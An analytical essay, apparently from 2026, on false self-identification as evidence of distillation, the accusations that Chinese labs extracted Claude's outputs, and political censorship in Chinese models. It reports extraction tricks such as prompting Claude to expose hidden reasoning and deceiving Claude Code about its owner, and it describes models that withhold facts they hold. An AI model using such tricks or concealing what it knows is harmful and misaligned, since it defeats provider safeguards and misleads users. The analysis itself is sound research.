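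A close parallel to the missing name comes from a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it lived in the 19th century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states. A name can also lead a model to a behaviour. After training on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German, a model told to respond as Pangolin replied in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

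*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adds support from inside the networks. It looked for patterns of internal activity that push a model towards a character, such as an evil one. In OLMo-3-7B, a smaller relative of Zhong's main student, these patterns emerged early in pretraining and stayed stable. They represent broad traits, however, and nobody has used this method to show that OLMo-3 contains a separate "Claude" character.

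A critic in the discussion of *The Persona Selection Model* objected that much of the evidence would have seemed to support the paper's idea whatever the results. One of the main findings is that models trained to write insecure code become malicious in other ways. If they had stayed harmless, the critic argued, supporters could have said that most insecure code comes from careless rather than malicious programmers. One of the paper's authors disagreed and pointed to the bird names, which the critic admitted were harder to explain away.

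The same objection applies to identity claims. If a model picks up a name along with a style, that fits the idea that fine-tuning selects a character. The imitation experiment found that the name did not follow the style, but this also fits if fine-tuning changes the character's tone and leaves its name alone. Because the idea fits both results, it predicted neither. A strong version would also imply that a model that takes on Claude's name takes on Claude's other traits, but a Qwen model that had begun to call itself Claude did not adopt Claude's positions on China.

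### Models that already have a name

Zhong repeated the experiment on ten models that had already been through post-training, and the results varied widely. Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed. The only change in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, was that it claimed to be GPT more often, and a model called Inkling changed only after training on Gemini's answers. The effects were largest in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The Qwen model claimed to be Claude in 0.6% of answers as released, 4.0% after training on the human answers and 40.3% after training on Claude's.

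Explicit training on a name could account for much of this resistance. An example in which the assistant says "I am Qwen" is far stronger evidence about the speaker than a turn of phrase. This would explain why the base versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B picked up names much more readily than their instruction-tuned versions. Some developers may start this training even earlier. Two Qwen3.5 base models often gave their own name before any fine-tuning, which suggests that Alibaba had included such examples in pretraining. But Zhong could not see how much identity training each model had received, so it is a guess that the most resistant models had received the most.

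The human control is also harder to interpret for these models. *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* found that GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3.1 readily gave their own names as released, but did so much less often after fine-tuning on human answers. Fine-tuning on AI answers caused a smaller drop. So when GPT-OSS claims to be GPT more often after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers than on human ones, some of the difference may be because it kept more of its original identity. This can't explain DeepSeek-V3.1's claims to be Claude, because its developer never named it Claude.

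## Whether a false name proves distillation

Distillation is the usual explanation when a model gives another company's name as its own. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* mentions DeepSeek V3 with ChatGPT and Kimi with Claude as familiar examples. For Kimi, the full argument goes like this:

1. Kimi claims to be Claude.
2. A model makes that claim only if it trained on Claude's answers.
3. Moonshot therefore trained Kimi on Claude's answers, and did so on purpose.

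### From the name to the training data

A hidden system prompt or a dishonest reseller can produce a false name without any training. A model that gives many different wrong names, like Perceptron Mk1, has probably just never learned its own.

Even a genuine and consistent claim can come from contamination. How much the claim proves depends on how often a model makes it without having trained on the supposed teacher's answers. By Bayes' rule, one answer of "I am Claude" multiplies the odds of such training by

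P(claim | trained on Claude's answers) / P(claim | not trained on them)

Zhong's figures for OLMo-3-32B give a rough idea of how strong the evidence from a false name is. The model claimed to be Claude about 19 times as often after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers as after training on human ones. It claimed to be GPT only about 1.5 times as often after training on GPT-4o's answers as after training on human ones. So for a model like this one, "I am Claude" is fairly strong evidence of distillation, while "I am ChatGPT" is almost none. The ratio for Claude is probably lower in newer models, whose pretraining data contains more of Claude's text. Repeated answers from one model also add less evidence than the first, because they all come from the same training.

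The language of the question also affects which name a model gives. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* points out that AI-written text in Chinese is much more likely to come from DeepSeek. A model that has to guess its name in Chinese may therefore answer "DeepSeek", which could explain why Claude sometimes does.

A false name is also very weak evidence of how much of the teacher's text the developer used, since Zhong produced one with only 1,000 everyday answers. It doesn't show intent either, because a developer can buy a dataset without knowing which model wrote it. iFlytek blamed shared datasets when Spark named OpenAI. Someone who deliberately distilled Claude on a large scale would have good reason to replace the name throughout the data, so a surviving "I am Claude" suggests carelessness at least as much as a plan.

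Developers also train their models not to use particular names, which can hide distillation from one model or wrongly suggest distillation from another. A model that never says "ChatGPT" may still have learned a great deal from ChatGPT. If its developer suppressed only that name, the model may give the next most likely one instead. Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 named Claude in about 95–100% of their wrong answers. Ordinary web contamination doesn't fully explain this, because it should mostly lead models to name ChatGPT, the assistant people write about most. Training on Claude's answers could explain the preference for Claude, but so could training the models not to name OpenAI.

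### Greenblatt's probes of Kimi K3

In July 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tested how Kimi K3 identifies itself by prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting the model continue. K3 produced identifiers such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, which programmers use to request a specific dated version of Claude. Claude models never give these identifiers when they describe themselves.

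K3 can't have learned the identifiers by imitating Claude's descriptions of itself, so it must have learned them from text where something other than Claude supplied them. Anthropic's service returns a record with each answer that includes the identifier, and a developer who saved those records could have left the identifier in the training data. But public code and documentation contain the same identifiers. The finding shows that K3's training data included detailed and fairly recent material about Claude, but not where Moonshot got it.

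Greenblatt's Qwen and GPT comparison models never claimed to be Claude, so his questions do not prompt every model to make that claim. But these comparisons can't distinguish distillation from contamination. Doing so would require a model pretrained on the same recent web text as K3 but never trained on Claude's answers, and outsiders have no such model.

His other findings suggest more than one source. K3 described its values in phrases like Claude's, but its hidden reasoning was closer in style to that of OpenAI's reasoning models. Reminders not to name OpenAI as its creator also appeared in that reasoning three times as often as reminders not to name Anthropic. Moonshot had apparently trained K3 harder not to name OpenAI, so the absence of "ChatGPT" from K3's answers is hard to interpret.

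### A score for distillation

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to use false names to measure distillation. They started with 50 prompts about a model's developer, location and technology. A program called GPTFuzz repeatedly rewrote the prompts to get past the model's learned answers about itself, and GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer contradicted the facts. The "strict" score counts only answers in which the model claims a wrong identity. The "hard" score also requires that the prompt contain no identity-related keywords.

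GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.25 on the strict measure but only 0.07 on the hard one, so most of its answers giving a wrong identity failed the check for leading prompts. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts involve role-play or push the model towards an answer.

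They interpret a high score as a high degree of distillation. Their own results for models with known histories contradict this:

| Model | Strict score, pretrained base model | Strict score, instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.208 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.211 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |

A finished assistant is the base model plus more training, so it has seen every AI-written answer that the base saw. Lee and colleagues nevertheless conclude that base models are more distilled than finished assistants, because the assistants score lower on their measure. The score fell because post-training taught the model its own name. Microsoft's Phi-4 poses a similar problem for the measure. Microsoft openly used GPT's answers to build it, yet it did not get the highest score, because it usually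 said that Microsoft had developed it, alone or with OpenAI. Lee and colleagues suspect that Microsoft had carefully prepared the data about Phi-4's identity.

Their other measure ignores the names models give themselves. Instead, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how closely one model's answers resemble another's in style, logic and content. With GPT-4o as the reference, Phi-4 and GLM-4-Plus both averaged 4.05, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Qwen-Max 4.17. Microsoft designed Phi-4 around GPT, so either several other companies distilled GPT more heavily than Microsoft did, or models resemble GPT-4o for other reasons.

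The R1 family offers a better test, because DeepSeek has said which models are R1's students. On mathematics problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored 3.78 for similarity to R1, its actual teacher, and 3.76 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview. The measure barely distinguishes the two, probably because R1 and o1-preview are so alike. R1 scored 4.68 for similarity to o1-preview, higher than OpenAI's own o1 did. The six students trained on the same samples, but their similarity to R1 ranged from 3.24 to 3.78 and mostly rose with size. Lee and colleagues say larger students learn more of the teacher's patterns, but larger models also solve more of the problems correctly, and correct solutions tend to look alike.

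Lee and colleagues checked the measure by training a small Qwen model on their evaluation data. The model's similarity score rose with each training pass, from 3.55 to 4.22 on one set of prompts, which confirms that imitation makes answers more similar. But they use the score to infer imitation from similarity, and the R1 results are evidence against that inference.

The paper's observations of Qwen-Max are more persuasive than either score. Claude accounted for 32% of Qwen-Max's strict wrong identities, whereas the open Qwen2.5 models mostly named GPT. Under pressure, Qwen-Max often refused to play a role and then identified itself as Claude, in wording strikingly close to Claude's own. The name, the refusal and the wording are unlikely to have occurred together by chance, but Qwen-Max could have learned all three from copies of Claude's answers on the web.

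### Identifying a teacher by its writing

Writing style is harder to remove from training data than a name, so classifiers that recognise style might be a better test. In *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, a classifier tested under controlled conditions nearly always matched a student model's writing to the model that had written its training data, even when that model had been imitating another.

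That experiment started from known base models and compared a few possible teachers. A classifier trained on five assistants, like the one Sun and colleagues built, assigns every text to one of the five, even if the text comes from a model that learned from none of them. Showing that a student model inherited a trait from a teacher also requires the student's base model and a control, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model.

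The stylistic evidence on K3 is also mixed. Three strong models attributed almost all of its texts to Claude when asked to name the author. But a July 2026 test of seven models, in situations where lying would be advantageous, found less resemblance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its answers, K3 in 11% and GPT-5.2 in none. Dashes appeared in 95% of K3's answers, 92% of GPT-5.2's and none of Sonnet's, so K3 was closer to GPT-5.2 than to Sonnet on both features. The researchers chose these features by hand for one narrow kind of conversation, so the results don't outweigh judgements of whole texts, but they do show that K3's resemblance to Claude depends on what one measures.

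### Anthropic's account records

A teacher model's developer has evidence that outsiders lack, because it can see who sends the requests. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment methods and other data attached to the requests, and that in Moonshot's case the data matched the public profiles of senior staff.

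DeepSeek reportedly had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects. If so, DeepSeek trained its models to censor using data from a model that does not share China's censorship. Auditors therefore can't assume that a student model's censorship came from a censored teacher.

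In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. In a letter to two US senators, it alleged 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much higher figures and names seven companies.

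| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
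| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

Much of this traffic was meant to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's service returns a coded reference instead of the raw reasoning to make copying harder. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. Alibaba instead added a fixed instruction to every request, which made Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer, and used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. SenseTime allegedly bought conversations that intermediaries had recorded, so a company can acquire Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests.

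The September report also raises the possibility that Claude itself wrote some of the answers in the name tests. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as Kimi's, almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. If a tester's question was among them, the answer "I am Claude" was true. This could explain why K3 called itself Claude on 17 July and had stopped by 20 July. It does not explain the dated identifiers, which Claude does not give. It also fits poorly with the fact that K3 used the name Claude in only half its answers when the system prompt told it that it was Claude.

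Testers can check for such substitutions. One method is to ask for numbers that a model only just remembers, since two models rarely remember and forget the same ones. Across 16 commercial services, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense and raised no false alarms. A simpler check for K3 is to run its open weights on the tester's own computer, where the model can't pass questions to Claude. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) expected the weights to be released by 27 July.

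Account records are better evidence of distillation than any text a student model generates about itself, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic has described the records without publishing them. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and in its February post it uses the accusations to argue for export controls it supports.

The counts also do not show how much Claude contributed to any particular model, because not every exchange becomes a training example. Most of Zhipu's exchanges were for cleaning data it had already collected. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which gives a student model scores to learn from but none of Claude's writing. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so exchanges from the second half of that month came too late to be used in training it.

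### The joint advisory

In September 2026 three US agencies also accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, under its brand Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

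The advisory links particular teachers to particular students, so we can roughly check whether the names students give match their alleged teachers. NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot used GPT-4o's data to train Kimi K2. Yet when K2 gave a wrong name, it was almost always Claude. If the agencies are right, anyone who relied on that name would have missed GPT-4o. The agencies also say that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product. A student trained on answers collected that way could learn from Claude and still give MiniMax's name. *Some models don't identify with their official name* could not test MiniMax's models for false names, because every available host added a hidden system prompt.

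Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with other evidence. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but that would not explain how DeepSeek distilled two models before their release.

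They also say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic's September report connects Moonshot mainly with the Opus models, and the only company it names as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which eventually gave up. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates a restriction on Fable 5 to 12 June, so Moonshot would have needed to collect the data before then or get around the restriction. These discrepancies don't show that the central accusation is false, but they are reasons not to treat the advisory as a precise record of which models were trained on which.

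### Replies to the accusations

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June. DeepSeek has said that the OpenAI answers in its pretraining data came from ordinary web pages, but it said this before these accusations and did not address Claude.

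The Chinese government has been more direct. After the White House issued a memo in April accusing entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that the embassy also said Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. Neither statement addresses the account records. Lawfare reports that by July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for distilling American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were possible.

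Another reply is that distillation is common practice. Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese institutions, call it a widely adopted technique and say its popularity has discouraged researchers from examining it critically. They want developers to be more open about it, but they also forbid competitors from using their method against each other. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate technique and says that AI companies routinely distil their own models. It objects to fraud and to distillation without permission, and no test of a student model can detect either. A technical link between two models reveals little about permission. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, has the weights of Moonshot's Kimi, and Moonshot approved this.

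Others doubt that distillation explains how good K3 is. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. K3 had just topped one of Arena's coding leaderboards, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. A model that only imitated others would be unlikely to outperform them, so K3's ranking is evidence against the agencies' view that distillation is the core of such models. It is much weaker evidence that Moonshot used no answers from Claude, because a developer can train a model on another model's answers and then improve it with reinforcement learning.

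## What political censorship in a teacher model consists of

Censorship is harder to count than a false name, which a tester can search for directly. It takes several forms, and a test for one can miss the others. DeepSeek's R1 rarely refused the political questions it censored, and usually gave a fluent answer that repeated the Chinese government's position. Testers, or developers cleaning training data, would have found very little of this censorship by searching for "I'm sorry".

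### Refusals that most models share

Nearly all assistants refuse to explain how to build a bomb or break into a company's network. Naseh and colleagues call this global censorship. Local censorship is censorship that models from other countries or developers don't share, and it includes distorted answers as well as refusals. To identify it, a tester has to put the same questions to reference models.

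A model may refuse a prompt about a topic that is sensitive in China for reasons unrelated to Chinese political censorship. Naseh and colleagues found that o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model, also censored about 83% of an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful that happened to concern China, so a student's refusal of such a prompt is not evidence that it learned from a Chinese teacher.

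The choice of reference models also affects whether a refusal looks specific to Chinese models. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta's independent Oversight Board asked ten models, nearly all of them American, for material criticising various governments. The average refusal rate was 34% for countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% for freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump, while Grok 4 Fast refused no political requests. If a Chinese model also refused the Xi flyer, comparing it with Claude would suggest that the refusal is common among models elsewhere, whereas comparing it with Grok would suggest that it is specific to Chinese models.

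### Four forms

The most visible form of censorship is refusal. When asked to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, R1 replied that it could not answer and was an assistant designed to be "helpful and harmless". Models refuse dangerous requests in much the same words, so the user may not realise that the refusal was political.

Recitation looks more like an answer. When Naseh and colleagues asked R1 about the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, its response was that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come, with nothing about how the movement arose. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which some Chinese models also recited China's official positions when asked about human rights or ethnic minorities in other countries, sometimes without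 mentioning the country in question.

A model can also make a false statement. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes a Chinese model that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Liu was a Chinese writer and human rights defender who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention. This form is the hardest to attribute to censorship, because language models also invent biographies of people they know little about.

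Finally, a model's answer can omit what appears in its reasoning. When Naseh and colleagues asked QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, to summarise what had happened in Tiananmen Square, its reasoning covered the start of the protests in April 1989, the declaration of martial law and the killings on 3–4 June. The final answer contained none of this and called the topic too sensitive to summarise. That answer is also a refusal, so one response can show two forms of censorship. If a developer trained a student on the whole response, the training data would include both the facts and an example of withholding them.

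### What Chinese law requires

The main rules are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the agency issued with six other state bodies. Article 4, as Pan and Xu quote it, requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, or that harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. Companies completed this process for 238 services in 2024. Article 21 makes violations punishable under existing laws, including those on cybersecurity and data.

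The Measures cover services offered to the public in China. They do not specifically require a company to censor a model that people download and run abroad. But providers must screen out illegal content and retrain their models to prevent it, and retraining changes the weights. If a company then publishes the same weights, the downloaded model will be censored too.

Companies have changed their training data and their filters to comply. After an enforcement campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that 360 had improved its software for blocking politically sensitive content. Pan and Xu also quote the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, on audits in which officials looked for high rates of "appropriate responses" to sensitive questions. That could be one reason R1 recites more than it refuses, since a recitation would presumably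 count as an appropriate response.

### Weights and filters

A chat service can censor answers even if its model doesn't. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied five Chinese services in March 2025. They asked each one 80 potentially sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each, and recorded the traffic between the browser and the company's server. When they asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", the model's answer, Xi Jinping, reached their computer, but the website then showed only a warning about inappropriate content.

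Some filters block a question before the model begins to answer. Others act after a web search or while the answer is arriving.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Most common point of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | During or after the answer |
| Kimi | 117 | During or after the answer |
| DeepSeek | 88 | During or after the answer |
| Qwen | 62 | Before the answer |
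| Doubao (ByteDance) | 14 | Before the answer |

As with R1, the best test is to run the open weights privately. When run this way, QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions that Naseh and colleagues collected, but the same model was much more restricted on Alibaba's website.

If the weights are closed, the tester has to look for traces of a filter. DeepSeek and Kimi mark a blocked answer with an explicit content-filter code in the traffic, and Qwen returns an error. Text that appears on the screen and then vanishes is another clear sign. A model's own refusal normally arrives a few words at a time, like any other answer, so a refusal that arrives all at once, as Baidu-Chat's sometimes did, suggests a filter. Doubao is harder to test because it displays the filter's apology as if the model had written it, but a pop-up suggesting a new topic reveals the filter.

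Repeating the question is less useful for telling a filter from a trained refusal. Filters that acted on questions were very consistent, but a well-trained refusal can be just as consistent. Filters that acted on answers were inconsistent, probably because the model worded its answer differently each time. Of the 349 questions blocked at that stage, only 29 were blocked in all five attempts.

Programming interfaces can have filters too. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara sent 646 topics to R1 through DeepSeek's official interface. The interface rejected four with the message "Content Exists Risk" and returned an empty reply for another eight.

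Some published test results therefore reflect a service more than the model behind it. For example, Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* found that none of three Chinese chatbots would give any information about Liu Xiaobo. One reply ended with "Let's change the subject", which closely resembles a message that Ablove and colleagues traced to Baidu-Chat's filter.

The difference also matters in distillation. A developer who runs a teacher's open weights avoids the company's filters, but one who collects answers through the company's service may also collect the filters' refusal messages. A student trained on those messages would learn to refuse questions that the teacher would have answered.

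### How R1dacted chose its questions

Naseh and colleagues assembled a large set of questions to study R1's censorship:

1. They collected 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, using an archive kept by the news organisation China Digital Times, and drew up 96 sensitive categories.
2. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions about these categories. A series of filters extracted many more from two collections of about 85 million posts each, one from Twitter and one from Reddit.
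3. They removed any question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or a small Llama model flagged as unsafe.
4. They put the remaining questions to R1 and kept only the ones it censored.

About 10,030 English questions were left. Because of the last step, R1's censorship rate on this set is 100%, so the set can't show how often R1 censors political questions in general. Of R1's answers, 97.3% were recitations and 2.7% were refusals.

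Those percentages cover only two of the four forms, because Naseh and colleagues counted only recitations and refusals that came without reasoning. In later tests, they used a classifier instructed not to count factual errors as censorship. R1 may have made false statements or left out facts from its reasoning, but this method would not have counted either.

A fairer estimate comes from 30 new questions that GPT-4.1 wrote in each of the 96 categories, which were not selected by R1's answers. R1 censored all 30 questions in 66 categories, and more than 90% in 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrialisation campaign. A category in which R1 censored all 30 questions could still have a true rate of about 90%, and the categories came mostly from material that Chinese censors had removed. But these results leave little doubt that R1 censors most direct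 questions on such subjects.

R1's censorship depends heavily on the type of request. Naseh and colleagues saw no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate the deleted articles instead of answering questions about them. A training set of R1's summaries could therefore cover Tiananmen and Taiwan without containing any censorship.

### Other languages and DeepSeek-V3

Naseh and colleagues also translated the 10,030 questions. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. These three rates are more fairly compared with each other than with the 100% for English, because Naseh and colleagues had selected only questions that R1 censored in English, and it might have answered some of those normally on a second attempt. They suggest that the differences between languages may reflect how much attention DeepSeek gave each one when it trained the model to censor.

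The same problem affects the comparison with DeepSeek-V3, the earlier assistant whose fine-tuning data DeepSeek partly reused for R1 and its students. V3 censored about 13% of the questions, reciting in response to 12.9% and refusing another 0.5%. Most of its refusals concerned the Tiananmen massacre. V3 was clearly less censored than R1 on these questions, but the set leaves out everything that V3 censors and R1 does not. Comparing the two models overall would require questions chosen without looking at either model's answers.

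### Nine models and 145 political questions

Pan and Xu chose their questions independently of the models' answers. They took 145 from three sources: events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and pages of the Chinese Wikipedia that the government had blocked individually. They asked each of nine models the questions in up to 100 separate conversations.

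In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but language made less difference than the model's country of origin.

Chinese models might refuse more for reasons unrelated to censorship, such as weaker technology or different customers. Pan and Xu tested this with 30 of the questions, about subjects that people can discuss publicly in China. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, so a general tendency to refuse can't explain most of the overall gap.

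The evidence that the law caused the refusals is weaker. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. But it came from an academic group, and one early model isn't enough to separate the effect of the law from the effects of its other differences. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish a causal link.

They also counted answers that missed every key fact. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models and about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM. A high refusal rate therefore did not always come with a high rate of false or empty answers.

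Differences between the studies could explain why DeepSeek refused 36% of the time in Pan and Xu's tests, while in R1dacted, R1 hardly ever refused, almost always reciting instead. The questions were different, and the studies may have tested different DeepSeek models. Pan and Xu also used the companies' APIs, so filters could have produced some of the refusals they counted.

### Comparing R1's reasoning with its answers

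Qiu and colleagues looked for omissions by comparing R1's reasoning with its final answers. They asked it in Chinese to comment on each of their 646 topics, which also came from China Digital Times. In 72 cases (11.1%), the reasoning contained words from the topic but the final answer contained none. This never happened with 20 control topics, such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

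The method is crude because an answer can discuss a topic without repeating its exact words, and 20 control topics are too few to show how often that happens. But Qiu and colleagues read the 72 answers and found that most concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Ordinary rewording alone would not make those subjects more common.

They also tried to estimate what R1 would have said without suppression by giving its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 as a new prompt and using V3's output as the expected answer. R1's actual answers were less likely to contain words such as "transparency", "fact" and "government". They were also less likely to contain "review", "suggestion" and "improve", which V3 may have used because it treated the reasoning as a text to review. V3 is itself censored on some of these subjects, and it would have written differently from R1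 anyway. The keyword counts are therefore better evidence of omission than this comparison.

The audit and R1dacted also differ on R1's reasoning. Naseh and colleagues found that R1's censored answers skip the reasoning altogether, whereas Qiu and colleagues got reasoning for all but 12 topics. The wording of the requests may explain some of the difference. The audit's "Please comment on this social issue" is less direct than the questions in R1dacted, and R1 did not censor summaries or translations at all.

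### Models that know what they withhold

Any of these forms could come from ignorance, since a model trained mostly on censored Chinese text might never have learned who Liu Xiaobo was. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested this possibility on two Qwen3 models with 90 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen, the Falun Gong religious movement and the treatment of the Uyghurs. For comparison, they extracted more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1 mini's answers and checked those facts with another model.

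Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller Qwen model normally revealed 26% of the facts. After general training in honesty, it revealed 73%. The training examples were unrelated to the censored subjects, so the model must already have contained the missing facts.

When Casademunt and colleagues showed both models their own answers as if another model had written them, the models spotted the false ones almost as accurately as GPT-4.1 mini did. Simpler prompt changes, without any training, brought out withheld facts in larger models too, including an updated version of R1.

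The 73% doesn't apply to every censored subject, because Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the larger Qwen model sometimes answered truthfully. But for many well-known events, the censorship evidently changes a model's answers more than the information stored in it. A student's base model may also contain the facts that a censored teacher withholds. Training on the teacher's answers could then teach the student to withhold those facts without erasing them.

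### Government tests and newer models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested how much Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's line. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American reference models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1's rate on one dataset was 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models.

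CAISI then enlarged its question set and tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. On average, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its result in Chinese was about the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Because the questions had changed, these figures can't be compared with the earlier ones for V3.1.

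CAISI's scores also can't be compared with the rates in R1dacted, because CAISI counts talking points. A model could repeat some talking points in every answer and still score well below 100%, while a flat refusal would presumably score zero. CAISI's later reports don't cover political answers. CAISI (2026) covered only the capabilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and UK AISI and CAISI tested only Kimi K3's hacking ability.

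According to CEPA, a policy institute, Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service reported in 2026 that DeepSeek "conceals key information" about Estonia's security and inserts Chinese propaganda.

Private tests from autumn 2026 cover newer models. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. The models gave balanced answers in only 17–41% of cases, and otherwise repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, found that DeepSeek's latest model still often refused political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused, and often endorsed official positions instead.

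Ozerov also found Chinese models that criticised the government. When asked whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers. A Chinese teacher model therefore isn't necessarily heavily censored.

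## How much censorship reaches the student

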